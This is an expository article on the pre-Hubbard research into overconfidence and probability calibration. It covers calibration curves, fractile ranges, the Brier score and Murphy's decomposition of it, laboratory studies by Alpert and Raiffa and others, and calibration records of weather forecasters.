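# The overconfidence research behind calibration training, before Douglas Hubbard

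## What calibration is and how it was measured

Calibration training uses exercises to teach people to state probabilities and ranges that are right as often as those people expect. Of all the things a well-calibrated person calls 90% certain, about nine in ten are true. Douglas Hubbard, a management consultant, popularized the training among business readers in *How to Measure Anything* (2007), in which readers test themselves, see how far off they were and try again. Researchers in psychology, decision analysis and meteorology developed the parts of that exercise between 1906 and the early 1980s, and their findings are much of the reason to expect it to work.

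### One forecast and many

Most of this research treats a probability as a degree of belief, which has no correct value to compare it with and can be checked only against what happens. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early studies, gives the example of someone who assigns a probability of .7 to a proposition that turns out to be false. The outcome does not prove the person wrong, because a probability of .7 leaves a 30% chance that the proposition is false. A single case can disprove only a probability of 0 or 1. But if the same person assigns .7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 are true, something is wrong with the judgments as a set, because about 7,000 should have been true.

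A person is well calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of statements that prove true equals the probability the person assigned to them, for every probability the person uses. Researchers took a while to settle on the name. Lichtenstein and colleagues found roughly the same idea called "realism of confidence", "appropriateness of confidence" and "secondary validity" in the literature. Meteorologists call it "reliability", a word that already had another meaning in psychology.

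The example specifies independent events because a shared cause can make a sensible forecaster look badly calibrated. If ten business forecasts, each at 70%, all depend on whether there is a recession next year, a recession could make all ten fail even if the forecaster judged the risk sensibly. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) considered a person who regards a set of events as interchangeable, whose probabilities are consistent with one another, and who gets no news of outcomes along the way. They showed that this person should expect to be well calibrated on the set only if he or she also regards the events as independent. They thought the laboratory findings of overconfidence probably still held, but suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced".

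### Calibration curves

Laboratory researchers mostly used questions whose answers they could look up. *Probability Judgment Accuracy* (Yates, Zhu and colleagues, 1989) gives a typical two-choice question: which is farther north, London or New York? The person picks a city and then circles a probability, from 50% to 100%, that the pick is right. The scale starts at 50% because someone who guesses between two answers is right half the time.

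To draw a calibration curve, the researcher collects many such answers and groups them by stated probability, usually in bands such as 60% to 69%. The researcher then plots the proportion of right answers in each band against the average stated probability. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. If a person says 90% forty times and is right thirty times, the point is at 75%, below the diagonal, and the person is overconfident at that level. A point above the diagonal means underconfidence.

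On questions that use the whole scale from 0 to 100%, such as the chance of rain tomorrow, overconfidence can also appear as a point above the diagonal. If it rains on a quarter of the days when a forecaster says 10%, the forecaster was too sure that it would stay dry.

Calibration is a property of individuals, but most calibration curves in the early literature pool many people's answers because one person rarely answers enough questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that pooling is risky when the list of questions is short. A few deceptive questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, can make a whole group look overconfident. Using a longer list is one way to reduce this risk.

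### Ranges for uncertain quantities

Many practical questions have a number as the answer, such as a cost, a date or a distance. For these, researchers asked people for fractiles, which are values that the unknown quantity has a stated chance of falling below. For example, a person who gives 8,000 miles as the .25 fractile for the shortest distance from England to Australia thinks there is one chance in four that the true figure is lower. In many experiments, people gave five fractiles, the .01, .25, .50, .75 and .99, which together outline a person's whole range of belief.

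Two percentages then summarise a batch of answers. The interquartile index is the percentage of true values that fall between the .25 and .75 fractiles, and ideally it is 50. The surprise index is the percentage that fall outside the most extreme fractiles, and for the .01 and .99 fractiles the ideal is 2. If the ranges are too narrow, the interquartile index falls below 50 and the surprise index rises above 2, as Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa found with their Harvard students in 1969. A "90% range" runs from the .05 to the .95 fractile, so 10% of true values should fall outside a calibrated person's ranges.

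Both indices count only hits and misses. Someone could therefore get a hit rate of exactly 90% with worthless answers, by giving nine questions ranges wide enough to hold any conceivable value and the tenth a range that is certainly wrong. Probabilities have the same weakness, and the meteorologists had worked out a way to measure it in that case.

### The Brier score and Murphy's division of it

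Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could raise their marks by "playing the system", that is, by forecasting something other than what they expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that would remove the temptation. For a yes/no event, write 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, subtract that from the stated probability, and square the difference. The average over all forecasts is the Brier score. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% gets .25. (Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his own figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large.)

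Lower scores are better under this rule, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is p and states f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f equals p. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% has an expected score of .21 for stating 70% and .30 for stating 100%.

A single number does not reveal why a forecaster did well or badly. The meteorologist Allan Murphy supplied the division that researchers have used most, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). For a yes/no event it reads:

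score = c(1 − c) + calibration term − resolution term

Here c is the overall frequency of the event. The calibration term is the squared difference between each probability the forecaster used and how often the event followed it, averaged over all forecasts. The resolution term is the squared difference between each of those frequencies and c, also averaged over all forecasts. It measures how well the forecaster separates occasions when the event is likely from occasions when it is not.

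The algebra takes two steps. First, if the event happened with frequency o on the occasions given forecast f, the average squared error on those occasions is (f − o)² + o(1 − o). Second, the average of o(1 − o) over all occasions is c(1 − c) minus the average of (o − c)², where c is the event's overall frequency. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, credits the first step to another meteorologist, Frederick Sanders.

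Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. Forecaster A gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Forecaster B gives an 80% chance on 25 days, and it rains on 20 of them. On the other 75 days, B gives a 10% chance, and it rains on 10 of them.

| | c(1 − c) | Calibration term | Resolution term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | .21 | 0 | 0 | .21 |
| Forecaster B | .21 | .0008 | .0833 | .1275 |

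B's 80% forecasts are exactly right. The 10% forecasts are slightly off, since it rained on 13.3% of those days, and that gap accounts for the whole .0008. The resolution term is calculated from the distance of 80% and 13.3% from the overall 30%: .25 × .5² plus .75 × .1667², or .0833. A is perfectly calibrated, but B's forecasts are more useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because A's add nothing to a table of past rainfall. Brier cautioned in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show that forecasts are useful. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, use the phrase "well-calibrated but clearly useless" for a forecaster who always states the long-run frequency.

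B's fault is also easier for someone else to repair. A listener with B's record can read every "10%" as 13.3% and bring the score down to .1267. Relabelling doesn't help A, who has not sorted the days at all. Zhu and Ebert, writing on forecast verification, say that in general statistical correction can fix reliability after the fact but cannot improve resolution.

For weather, the first term in Murphy's formula, c(1 − c), depends on the climate, and subtracting it can change which forecaster looks better. Yates imagines two diagnosticians with scores of .13 and .23, where lower is better. If 10% of the first one's patients have the disease and 45% of the second's do, c(1 − c) is .09 for the first and .2475 for the second. Subtracting it leaves .04 and −.0175, so the second diagnostician is more skilful. On two-choice questions, c is instead the proportion of right picks, so the term depends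 on how much the person knows.

Because the calibration term squares the errors, it is the same for overconfidence and underconfidence. To tell which one is present, one has to look at the curve or subtract the percentage of right answers from the average confidence.

A trainee who aims only for good calibration can achieve it by forecasting as forecaster A does. To guard against this, Lichtenstein and colleagues advised trainers to show people the separate parts of the score after every session, hoping trainees would improve the calibration part without giving up much resolution.

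### Why short tests mislead

A ten-question test is convenient but far too short to measure calibration reliably. Someone whose "90%" ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time will still get nine or more out of ten about 5% of the time, and may conclude that they need no training. A perfectly calibrated person will get seven or fewer about 7% of the time, and be wrongly told that their ranges are too narrow.

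A hundred questions give a much better estimate of a single hit rate than ten do. For a person whose true rate is 90%, the standard deviation due to chance falls from about 9.5 percentage points on ten questions to 3 on a hundred. A calibration curve needs more questions, because it divides the answers among several levels of confidence. If a hundred answers are spread evenly over the six levels from 50% to 100%, each level has only about 17. At a true rate of 70%, the standard deviation due to chance is then about 11 percentage points.

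Lichtenstein and colleagues tested the problem by simulating an assessor who says .2 when she should say .35, and .8 when she should say .7. Their preliminary result was that the probability of her appearing perfectly calibrated on a 100-item test could be as high as .5. Emir Shuford and Thomas Brown had assumed that calibration curves are straight lines, which leaves much less to estimate. They reported fairly stable results from tests of 15 and 20 items, but gave no supporting detail. Lichtenstein and colleagues were "less sanguine" about such small tests, and their simulation gives good reason to agree with them.

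They also calculated that a training experiment with eight sessions of 100 to 200 questions each would need 800 to 1,600 questions, a burden on both the experimenter and the trainee. With fewer questions, the trainer may well give false feedback, telling someone who is overconfident that she is underconfident, and the experimenter has little statistical power to detect any effect of training. People selected for a bad score on a short first test will also tend to do better on the second without any training, because part of the bad score was bad luck. An improvement from one short test to the next is therefore weak evidence that training worked, unless an untrained group also took both tests.

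### The review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips

Much of what later writers know about this research comes from one review, which exists in several versions. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff of the Oregon Research Institute and Lawrence Phillips of Brunel University wrote the 1976 report for the Pentagon's research agency, which wanted better methods for decision making. A chapter followed in 1977. *Calibration of probabilities: The state of the art to 1980* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) extended the survey and appeared in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, edited by Daniel Kahneman, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky.

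The versions are not interchangeable. In 1976 the authors wrote that there was little research on how well training could overcome poor calibration. By June 1981, in a technical report with the same title as the 1982 chapter, the summary had hardened: training "can improve calibration only to a limited extent". (Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), a blog post, reproduces the passage.)

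The 1976 report has two main parts. The first covers propositions that are either true or false, and includes weather forecasts, general-knowledge questions and experiments on hearing words through noise. The second covers uncertain quantities and the fractile method. The report calls the line between them somewhat arbitrary, since anyone can turn "the population of Brazil" into the proposition that Brazil has more than 85 million people. The distinction still matters in practice because the way an experimenter asks about a quantity can change how overconfident people look.

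Their main complaint was that the literature lacked theory. They called it "dust-bowl empiricism", a psychologist's jibe at gathering facts without ideas to organise them, and thought much of it had started from questions of the form "What would happen if we...?" They believed that efficient training would depend on understanding how people think when they arrive at a probability, and nobody had a developed account of that. *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report of the Navy-funded project that ran from 1980 to 1983 and produced the 1982 version, describes that version as still stronger on statistical theory than on psychological theory, like most of the studies it drew on.

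## Laboratory studies of untrained people

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa of Harvard wrote the most influential study of ranges, *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, in 1969. It circulated as a rough draft until 1982, when it was published in the same volume as the review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips. Decision analysts often have to ask a client or an expert for a range, and Alpert and Raiffa wanted to know how well untrained people supply one, whether they keep making the same mistakes, and whether they can be taught to do better. They tested the fractile method because they used it in their own practice.

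### Alpert and Raiffa's two experiments

The people in the first experiment were all taking courses at Harvard Business School and already knew the fundamentals of decision analysis. Each answered ten questions, two of them about the students themselves, such as what proportion of respondents preferred bourbon to scotch. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Alpert-Raiffa Experiment*, a class exercise from 2011, shows the format. Students read that the median Boston Red Sox player earned $1,000,000 in 1998, then estimate the .25 and .75 fractiles of the 2008 figure.

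Every Harvard student gave the .25, .50 and .75 fractiles and two extreme values. Alpert and Raiffa worded the extremes in four ways, and Lichtenstein and colleagues list the results:

| Wording of the extremes | Assessments | Surprises | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| .01 and .99 fractiles | 880 | 46% | 2% |
| .001 and .999 fractiles | 500 | 40% | 0.2% |
| Minimum and maximum possible values | 700 | 47% | 0% |
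| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" | 700 | 38% | not defined |

The wording made little difference to how often students were surprised. Those who gave .001 and .999 fractiles should have been surprised a tenth as often as those who gave .01 and .99, but they were surprised almost as often. The .25 to .75 range was also too narrow. Only a third of true values fell inside it, when half should have. For a few students, Alpert and Raiffa fitted a smooth curve to the three middle fractiles and read the extremes off the curve. This produced no fewer surprises, which suggests that the students didn't only have trouble imagining one-in-a-hundred events.

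The second experiment used three new groups. They answered ten questions, received a long report explaining the results, and were urged to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" Then they answered ten new questions. In two of the groups, with 1,670 assessments per round, surprises fell from 39% to 23%. In the third, with 600, they fell from 21% to 9%. The average across all three, weighted by number of assessments, fell from about 34% to 19%. The interquartile index rose from about 34 to 44, so the students also widened the middle of their ranges, although the slogan mentioned only the extremes.

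That is a large change for one round of feedback, but it still left more than nine times as many surprises as there should have been. Its cause is also unclear, because no group answered both sets of questions without getting the report in between. Practice might have helped, or the second set might have been easier. The mix of questions certainly mattered, since surprises in the first experiment were only 17% on the two questions about the students themselves. Results also varied between groups before any feedback. The third group, from a decision analysis course for students of other departments, started with about half as many surprises as the business students. And a person can follow a plea to spread the extremes by doubling every range, without getting any better at telling which questions they know about.

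If people only need to obey a request for wider ranges, an analyst could widen the ranges afterwards instead. In a normal distribution, the middle third lies within .43 standard deviations of the centre and the middle half within .67. If someone's 50% ranges hold a third of the true values, the ranges should therefore be about one and a half times as wide. Alpert and Raiffa thought that general advice of this kind was not good enough, because the errors varied so much between questions and between people. The statistician L. J. Savage, whom Lichtenstein and colleagues quote, warned that experts who suspect someone is correcting their figures may start to adjust them in advance.

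### Replications and changes of format

Other researchers soon got similar results. Hession and McCarthy (1974) asked 37 graduate students to estimate 55 quantities and found 47% surprises. They had told the students to check that the middle range held half the probability. Most of those who checked narrowed the range, and only 25% of true values fell inside it. Pickhardt and Wallace (1974) found 38% to 48% surprises before feedback, and offering course credit for good answers made no difference.

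Brown (1973) gave people much more help by supplying a long run of past figures with each of the 14 questions. Anyone estimating the consumer price index for December 1970, for example, could see its value for every quarter from March 1962 to June 1970. The surprise rate was still 42%. On 11 of the questions, a person who gave the lowest and highest past figures as the extremes would have had no surprises. On the other three, the figures had moved steadily in one direction, and roughly continuing the trend would have come close. Ignorance therefore cannot explain the result, and Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that people must have given a lot of weight to their own mistaken ideas.

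Selvidge (1975) was one of two studies that got much better results. It first asked respondents four questions about themselves and then asked for ranges for the group's answers, such as how many of the 500 people preferred scotch. The true answer fell outside the range 10% of the time when people gave five fractiles and 7% when they gave seven. Most of the gap between these results and Alpert and Raiffa's comes from the type of question, since the rate on their own two questions of this type was only 17%. People know a good deal about the tastes of others like themselves, and a proportion cannot go below 0 or above 100%.

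Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1975) asked five groups of seven to nine students to express their uncertainty about the same 20 quantities, but varied how they answered. Two groups supplied values for stated fractiles, which were expressed as odds for one of the groups. The experimenters gave the other three groups values and asked for the chances, with questions such as how likely it was that Canada had more than 25 million people in 1973.

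| What the students supplied | Interquartile index | Surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Values for fractiles | 42 | 34% |
| Values for fractiles expressed as odds | 53 | 24% |
| Probabilities for given values | 57 | 5% |
| Odds for given values | 47 | 5% |
| Odds for given values, on a logarithmic scale | 31 | 20% |

A difference between 34% and 5% is hard to attribute to the tiny groups, or to hints the given values may have given about where the answer lay. Pitz (1974), who had 44 students use both methods, also found that fractiles gave worse calibration, though weather forecasters estimating tomorrow's high temperature did slightly better with fractiles. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a recent paper that proposes a theory of how people make such judgments, lists the difference among the findings a theory has to explain: people are strongly overconfident when they produce their own ranges,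 but show little or no overconfidence when they judge ranges that someone gives them.

### Why the ranges are too narrow

The best-known explanation comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who in 1974 attributed the narrow ranges to anchoring. In their account, a person asked for the population of Canada first thinks of a single best guess, then moves up from it to get the .75 fractile and down from it to get the .25 fractile. The guess has too much influence, so the person stops moving too soon and the fractiles end up too close together.

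Anchoring also implies that people will be underconfident when the experimenter supplies a value, such as 25 million, and asks for a probability. The first number that comes to mind is likely to be 50%, and someone who then moves too little from it will say 70% where 90% was justified. Tversky and Kahneman had data that agreed with this, but Pitz's students were overconfident even when he supplied the value, so if they were anchoring, 50% was not the anchor. One of Selvidge's results is also awkward for the theory. People who gave the middle fractiles first had 8% surprises, while people who began with the extremes had 16%. If people stay too close to a central guess, writing down the middle first ought to produce more surprises. A defender of the theory could answer that people who have already written down a .75 fractile start from there when they move on to the .99, and so get further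 out.

Pitz attributed overconfidence to limited working memory. In his account, people solve a hard problem in stages, and to save effort they treat the result of each stage as certain when they start the next. For example, someone who estimates a country's population from its area and density may guess the area and then forget that it was a guess.

A newer explanation also covers the difference between formats. It assumes that people judge an unknown quantity by calling to mind a few plausible values, and that these are a fair sample of what the answer could be. Suppose a person thinks of four values and gives the lowest and highest as the ends of a range. The true value and the four imagined ones make five, each with a one-in-five chance of being the lowest and the same chance of being the highest, so the true value falls outside the range 40% of the time. Judging the probability that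 the quantity is below a given value, such as 25 million, is easier, because the share of imagined values below 25 million is a crude estimate but is right on average.

This would also explain why Alpert and Raiffa's different wordings had little effect, since a person with four values in mind would give the same lowest value however the question described it. The 40% should be given little weight, though, because it depends on the number four, which was chosen for the example. *The samplr package*, a 2026 paper on software for modelling judgment, uses the same idea and has each simulated person stop after imagining a fixed number of values.

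### Two-choice questions and the effect of difficulty

People are also overconfident on two-choice questions, but less so. *The Psychology of Confidence* describes a typical case in which people's confidence averages 80% but only 65% of their answers are right. As their confidence rises from 50% to 100%, the proportion right might rise only from 50% to 80%, so they are most overconfident when they say they are certain.

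In *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981) tested whether people are overconfident because they misunderstand the probability scale. They recruited 71 people through an advertisement in a student newspaper and asked each of them 200 questions, such as whether the spleen filters blood or lymph. About half first read three pages on what probabilities mean, with worked examples of good and bad calibration, and the rest got the usual short instructions. Average confidence was about 11 percentage points too high with the long instructions and about 9 with the short ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. All but five of the 71 people were overconfident. When they said they were certain, they were wrong nearly one time in five, which a misunderstanding of the scale is unlikely to explain, since "certain" is a familiar word.

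Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in 1980 that asking people to write down reasons why their answer might be wrong reduced overconfidence. In a later experiment from the same research programme, asking for reasons both for and against their answer did not help.

People are most overconfident on hard questions and become underconfident on easy ones, apparently because their confidence changes too little with difficulty. Someone might average 75% confidence on a test where they get 60% of the answers right, and 82% confidence on a test where they get 90% right. They would look overconfident on the first test and underconfident on the second.

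Ranges show signs of the same pattern, though the evidence is thinner. Pitz asked for ranges that should have contained a third of the true values. They contained 23% for the populations of countries, 27% for the heights of well-known buildings and 47% for the ages of famous people, which his students presumably knew most about. Pickhardt and Wallace ran a production game with 32 graduate students, in which the surprise rate was 32% for events three simulated days ahead and 7% for events one day ahead.

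Some of the effect of difficulty is a statistical artefact. Researchers usually call a question hard because many people got it wrong, and some of those people got it wrong through bad luck or a misleading clue that did not affect their confidence. Sorting questions this way makes the hard ones show overconfidence even if people are unbiased overall. *Overconfidence* (1999) reports three experiments designed to separate such artefacts from real psychological effects, and makes the general point that some common analyses mix the two.

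### The dispute over question selection

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) took this criticism further in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, arguing that people judge their own knowledge well and that experimenters had been asking them misleading questions.

Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed that people who don't know an answer infer it from cues, and base their confidence on how often those cues have been right. A German who doesn't know which of two cities is larger may remember that only one has a football team in the top division. Among West German cities of more than 100,000 people, the city with the team was the larger one in 91% of such pairs. Someone who has learned this from experience will say they are about 90% sure and, on pairs drawn at random, will be right about that often. But quiz writers prefer questions that catch people out. They ask whether New York or Rome is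 farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, and leave out easier pairs such as Berlin and Rome. Cues fail more often on these questions than in everyday life, so a sensible person looks overconfident. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, no earlier study had drawn its general-knowledge questions at random from a defined set.

The study tested 80 students at the University of Konstanz. The researchers drew 25 cities at random from a set of 65 West German cities and asked the students which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. They showed the usual overconfidence on the general-knowledge questions, averaging 66.7% confidence but answering only 52.9% correctly. On the city pairs, their confidence averaged 70.8% and they answered 71.7% correctly. Warning half the students that most people overestimate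 their knowledge made no difference to their confidence.

The students also estimated how many answers they had got right in each block of 50. On the general-knowledge questions, where their confidence in individual answers was 14 points too high, these estimates were off by only about one answer on average. They seem to have known that quizzes are harder than they look, but not to have applied that knowledge when judging each answer.

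One objection is that the city pairs were easier, and easy questions never show much overconfidence. Gigerenzer and colleagues addressed a related concern, that cities might be a special subject, by selecting 50 city pairs that students had got wrong as often as the general-knowledge questions. The overconfidence returned, which rules out subject matter as the explanation. But this result cannot separate the effect of selection from that of difficulty, because the chosen pairs were both selected and hard. Anyone who picks questions after seeing which ones people got wrong will find overconfidence among them. The theory predicts that random samples from a hard subject and an easy one will show no difference in overconfidence. Testing this would separate the two effects, but Gigerenzer and colleagues checked the prediction only against previously published results.

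In a second experiment, with 97 new students and a new sample of cities, a little overconfidence returned even on random pairs. It was 1.8 or 3.7 points, depending on the response scale, compared with 14 to 16 points on the general-knowledge questions. Overconfidence also appears outside quizzes. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, describes experiments by Lee Ross and colleagues in which people predicted their own and others' behaviour. Across more than 10,000 judgments, participants were overconfident by roughly 10 to 15 percent. Defenders of the older research also objected that people make large errors about frequencies too, so the accurate totals at Konstanz may not be typical.

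Still, the objection seriously weakens the two-choice results. A gap of 15 points on a quiz doesn't show how overconfident people are about questions that come up in their own lives. But the third assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) went too far when it said that overconfidence "may be an illusion created by research".

### Whether the objection applies to ranges

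Selection can distort studies of ranges too. An experimenter can choose surprising quantities, and the low rates for questions about the respondents' own group show how much the choice matters. But a range question has no misleading alternative to pick, and people can make their ranges as wide as they like. Brown's respondents had the past figures in front of them and still had 42% surprises. Above all, Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards gave their groups the same 20 quantities, and surprises were 34% when students supplied the values and 5% when they supplied probabilities. A bad choice of quantities would have hurt both groups, so something about producing a range makes it too narrow.

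Later studies also support the finding. In *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy called it "overprecision" to distinguish it from overestimating one's performance and from thinking oneself better than others. They found it the most persistent of the three and reported that 90% ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. In a more recent experiment, reported in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, people gave 90% ranges twice for each quantity under several sets of instructions. The ranges contained the true value between 30% and 35% of the time, with almost no difference between the instructions.

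Most of these results come from students. *Assessing probability distributions by the fractile method* (1986) tested practising managers, who are closer to the people Hubbard writes for. Groups with more statistical expertise and more managerial experience were better calibrated, and training improved their ranges.

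## Records and field tests of weather forecasters

Weather forecasters were putting numbers on their confidence decades before psychologists asked students to do it. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, proposed that every weather prediction should carry a number showing how likely the forecaster thought it was to come true. Cooke graded 1,951 predictions. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that 98.5% of those he marked 5 ("almost certain to be verified") came true, as did 93.8% of those he marked 4 ("normal probability") and 78.7% of those he marked 3 ("doubtful").

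The predictions Cooke graded as more certain came true more often, so he could tell his safer predictions from his riskier ones. But the grades were not probabilities, so they cannot show whether he was well calibrated. Someone who heard "doubtful" might have expected the prediction to fail half the time, but such predictions failed only about one time in five.

### Early American forecasts

In 1951 Williams asked eight Weather Bureau forecasters in Salt Lake City to assign a probability of 0, .2, .4, .6, .8 or 1.0 to rain or snow in each 12-hour period. Over 1,095 forecasts, their probabilities were too high across most of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the forecasters were hedging, since people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one.

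A later survey gives this idea some support. *Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) describes a 1972 questionnaire that 689 of the national service's forecasters returned. About half were influenced by how they thought the public would interpret their forecasts. Some moved their figures towards a plain yes or no, and others towards the long-run frequency of rain. A calibration curve for published forecasts therefore partly measures what forecasters are willing to say in public, which may differ from what they believe.

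Root (1962) found a different fault in 4,138 forecasts of rain and snow. Rain or snow fell more often than forecasters predicted when they gave low probabilities, and less often when they gave high ones. The forecasters were too sure in both directions, like the people in the laboratory studies, so being a professional did not guarantee good calibration. Sanders (1958) found better calibration in 12,635 forecasts of many kinds of event, including wind gusts, cloud and thunderstorms.

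### The national rain-probability programme

According to Winkler and Murphy's *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (1975), the Travelers Weather Service began issuing these probabilities to the public in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1955, and government offices in Los Angeles and San Francisco followed in 1956 and 1957. The Weather Bureau, which later became the National Weather Service, extended them to the whole country in 1965. *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reports that some forecasters and members of the public resisted at first.

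A "30% chance of rain" needs an exact definition before anyone can check it. Officially it meant the chance of at least a hundredth of an inch at a point in the forecast area, and the service checked it at one rain gauge. Winkler and Murphy analysed a year of forecasts from Hartford both with and without traces of rain too small to measure, because nobody was sure whether the forecasters had meant to count them. The choice changed which forecasts looked well calibrated. With traces counted, the six-hour forecasts were very well calibrated but the 12-hour forecasts were too low. Without them, the 12-hour forecasts were very well calibrated and the six-hour forecasts were too high.

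The most impressive evidence comes from forecasts that offices across the country made between April 1967 and March 1968. Lichtenstein and colleagues plotted a quarter of these data, using more than 16,800 forecasts for each curve. For the first period after the forecast, the stated probability differed from the actual frequency of rain by an average of only three percentage points. By the third period, the average error was still only five points. The forecasters also used high probabilities less often for the later periods, as they should when they know less.

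Allan Murphy gave two reasons why these results were better than the earlier ones. Forecasters had gained experience with probabilities, and they made these forecasts as part of their job. Some of the earlier data came from experiments, or from events to which forecasters did not usually assign probabilities.

### A familiar question and an unfamiliar one

An experiment in St. Louis tested how far this skill extended. From November 1972 to March 1973, each time they were on public forecasting duty, 14 forecasters gave the usual average chance of rain at a point in the area and the chance at each of five particular gauges. They also gave the chance of rain at one or more of 20 gauges spread across the area. Winkler and Murphy collected 771 sets of these forecasts.

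The forecasters did very well on the usual question. Their average probability was within 0.2 percentage points of the actual frequency of rain at the 20 gauges, which was 22.7%. They tended to be slightly too cautious, giving low probabilities that were a little too high and high ones that were a little too low.

The forecasters did much worse on the question about rain anywhere in the area. They gave it an average probability of 24%, but rain fell on at least one gauge in 33% of the periods. On 59 occasions they gave the whole area a lower chance of rain than one of the gauges inside it, although the chance for the area can't be lower than the chance for any gauge in it. On three-quarters of the occasions, they gave the same figure for every question.

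These errors may have come more from confusion about the question than from poor judgment about the weather. The instructions and answer sheets both defined each probability. But in the 1972 survey, only 40% of forecasters preferred the official definition of a rain probability, and 36% preferred to define it as the chance of rain somewhere in the area. Whatever the cause, forecasters who were well calibrated on a question they answered every day were badly wrong on a closely related one.

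### Temperature ranges in Denver

Rain forecasts resemble the laboratory's true-or-false questions. To test how well forecasters estimate ranges, Murphy and Robert Winkler, a decision researcher at Indiana University, asked four forecasters in Denver about the next high and low temperatures. The forecasters had an average of 26 years' experience, including nearly six years of giving probabilities. *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) describes the method and results in full.

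Two of the forecasters built ranges by repeatedly dividing the possible temperatures into equally likely parts. In the example from their instructions, a forecaster first decides that tomorrow's high is as likely to be above 92°F as below it. The forecaster then divides the temperatures below 92° into two equally likely parts at 84°. Dividing the part below 84° in the same way gives 79°, and two similar steps above 92° give 94° and 95°. The 50% range is then 84° to 94°, and the 75% range is 79° to 95°.

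The other two forecasters also began with a middle value, but then gave the probabilities that the temperature would fall within 5° and 9° ranges centred on it.

| Method | Forecasts | Stated probability | Temperatures inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% range | 132 | 50% | 45.5% |
| 75% range | 132 | 75% | 73.5% |
| Fixed 5° range | 122 | 60% on average | 46% |
| Fixed 9° range | 122 | 80% on average | 66% |

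With this many forecasts, the standard deviation due to chance is about four percentage points. The first pair's results are therefore consistent with perfect calibration, while the second pair were overconfident by 14 points on both ranges. The first pair achieved this with usefully narrow ranges. Their 50% ranges averaged 6.2°, compared with 14.8° for ranges based on the previous five years' temperatures for the same month.

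Some results were worse than the overall figures suggest. On forecasts for 24 hours ahead, the 50% ranges held only 39.4% of temperatures and the 75% ranges 66.7%. Together with the overall figures, that implies about 52% and 80% for the 12-hour forecasts. The forecasters widened their ranges only slightly for the longer period, too little to allow for the extra uncertainty. Results also differed between the two forecasters, whose 50% ranges held 37.5% and 52.9% of temperatures.

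The comparison between methods is also weak, because only two forecasters used each method and nobody tried both. Both pairs' middle values missed by roughly 4° on average, so the second pair was about as accurate as the first, and its problem was mainly overconfidence. But those two forecasters might have been overconfident with either method. Murphy and Winkler warned against generalising from four forecasters.

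The Denver result conflicts with the laboratory finding that people do better when they give probabilities for stated values than when they supply the values. One possible reason is that the fixed ranges in Denver were centred on the forecaster's own best guess. In the laboratory the experimenter chose the values, which may have made people think about answers far from their own.

The instructions may also have helped the first pair. The forecasters were told to check whether they would rather bet on the temperature falling inside or outside a range. In the printed example, the imaginary forecaster would rather bet on the outside and so widens the 50% range to 83° to 95°, and the experimenter remarks that beginners sometimes set the limits too close together. A similar check had led most of Hession and McCarthy's students to narrow their ranges.

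### Later results and a contrary study

A later experiment by Murphy and Winkler gave similar results with more data. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that in its 432 forecasts, 54% of temperatures fell inside the 50% ranges and 21% fell outside the 75% ranges (ideally 25%). Peterson, Snapper and Murphy (1972) had earlier collected 55 forecasts, in which 51% of temperatures fell inside the 50% range, 33% fell outside and the rest fell exactly on a boundary.

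Most of Alpert and Raiffa's students missed more often with their 98% ranges than these forecasters did with their 75% ranges. But the forecasters did not have to give a 98% range, so nobody knows how well they would have judged a one-in-a-hundred temperature.

Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from the American programmes and experiments that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. Staël von Holstein (1971) had found otherwise. The 28 participants, whom Lichtenstein and colleagues describe as weather forecasters, divided their probability among four or eight categories to forecast average temperatures up to five days ahead and total rainfall over the next five days. From the 1,269 forecasts, Lichtenstein and colleagues estimated that 30% of true values fell outside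 the 98% range and only 27% inside the middle 50% range, which is close to the results for untrained students.

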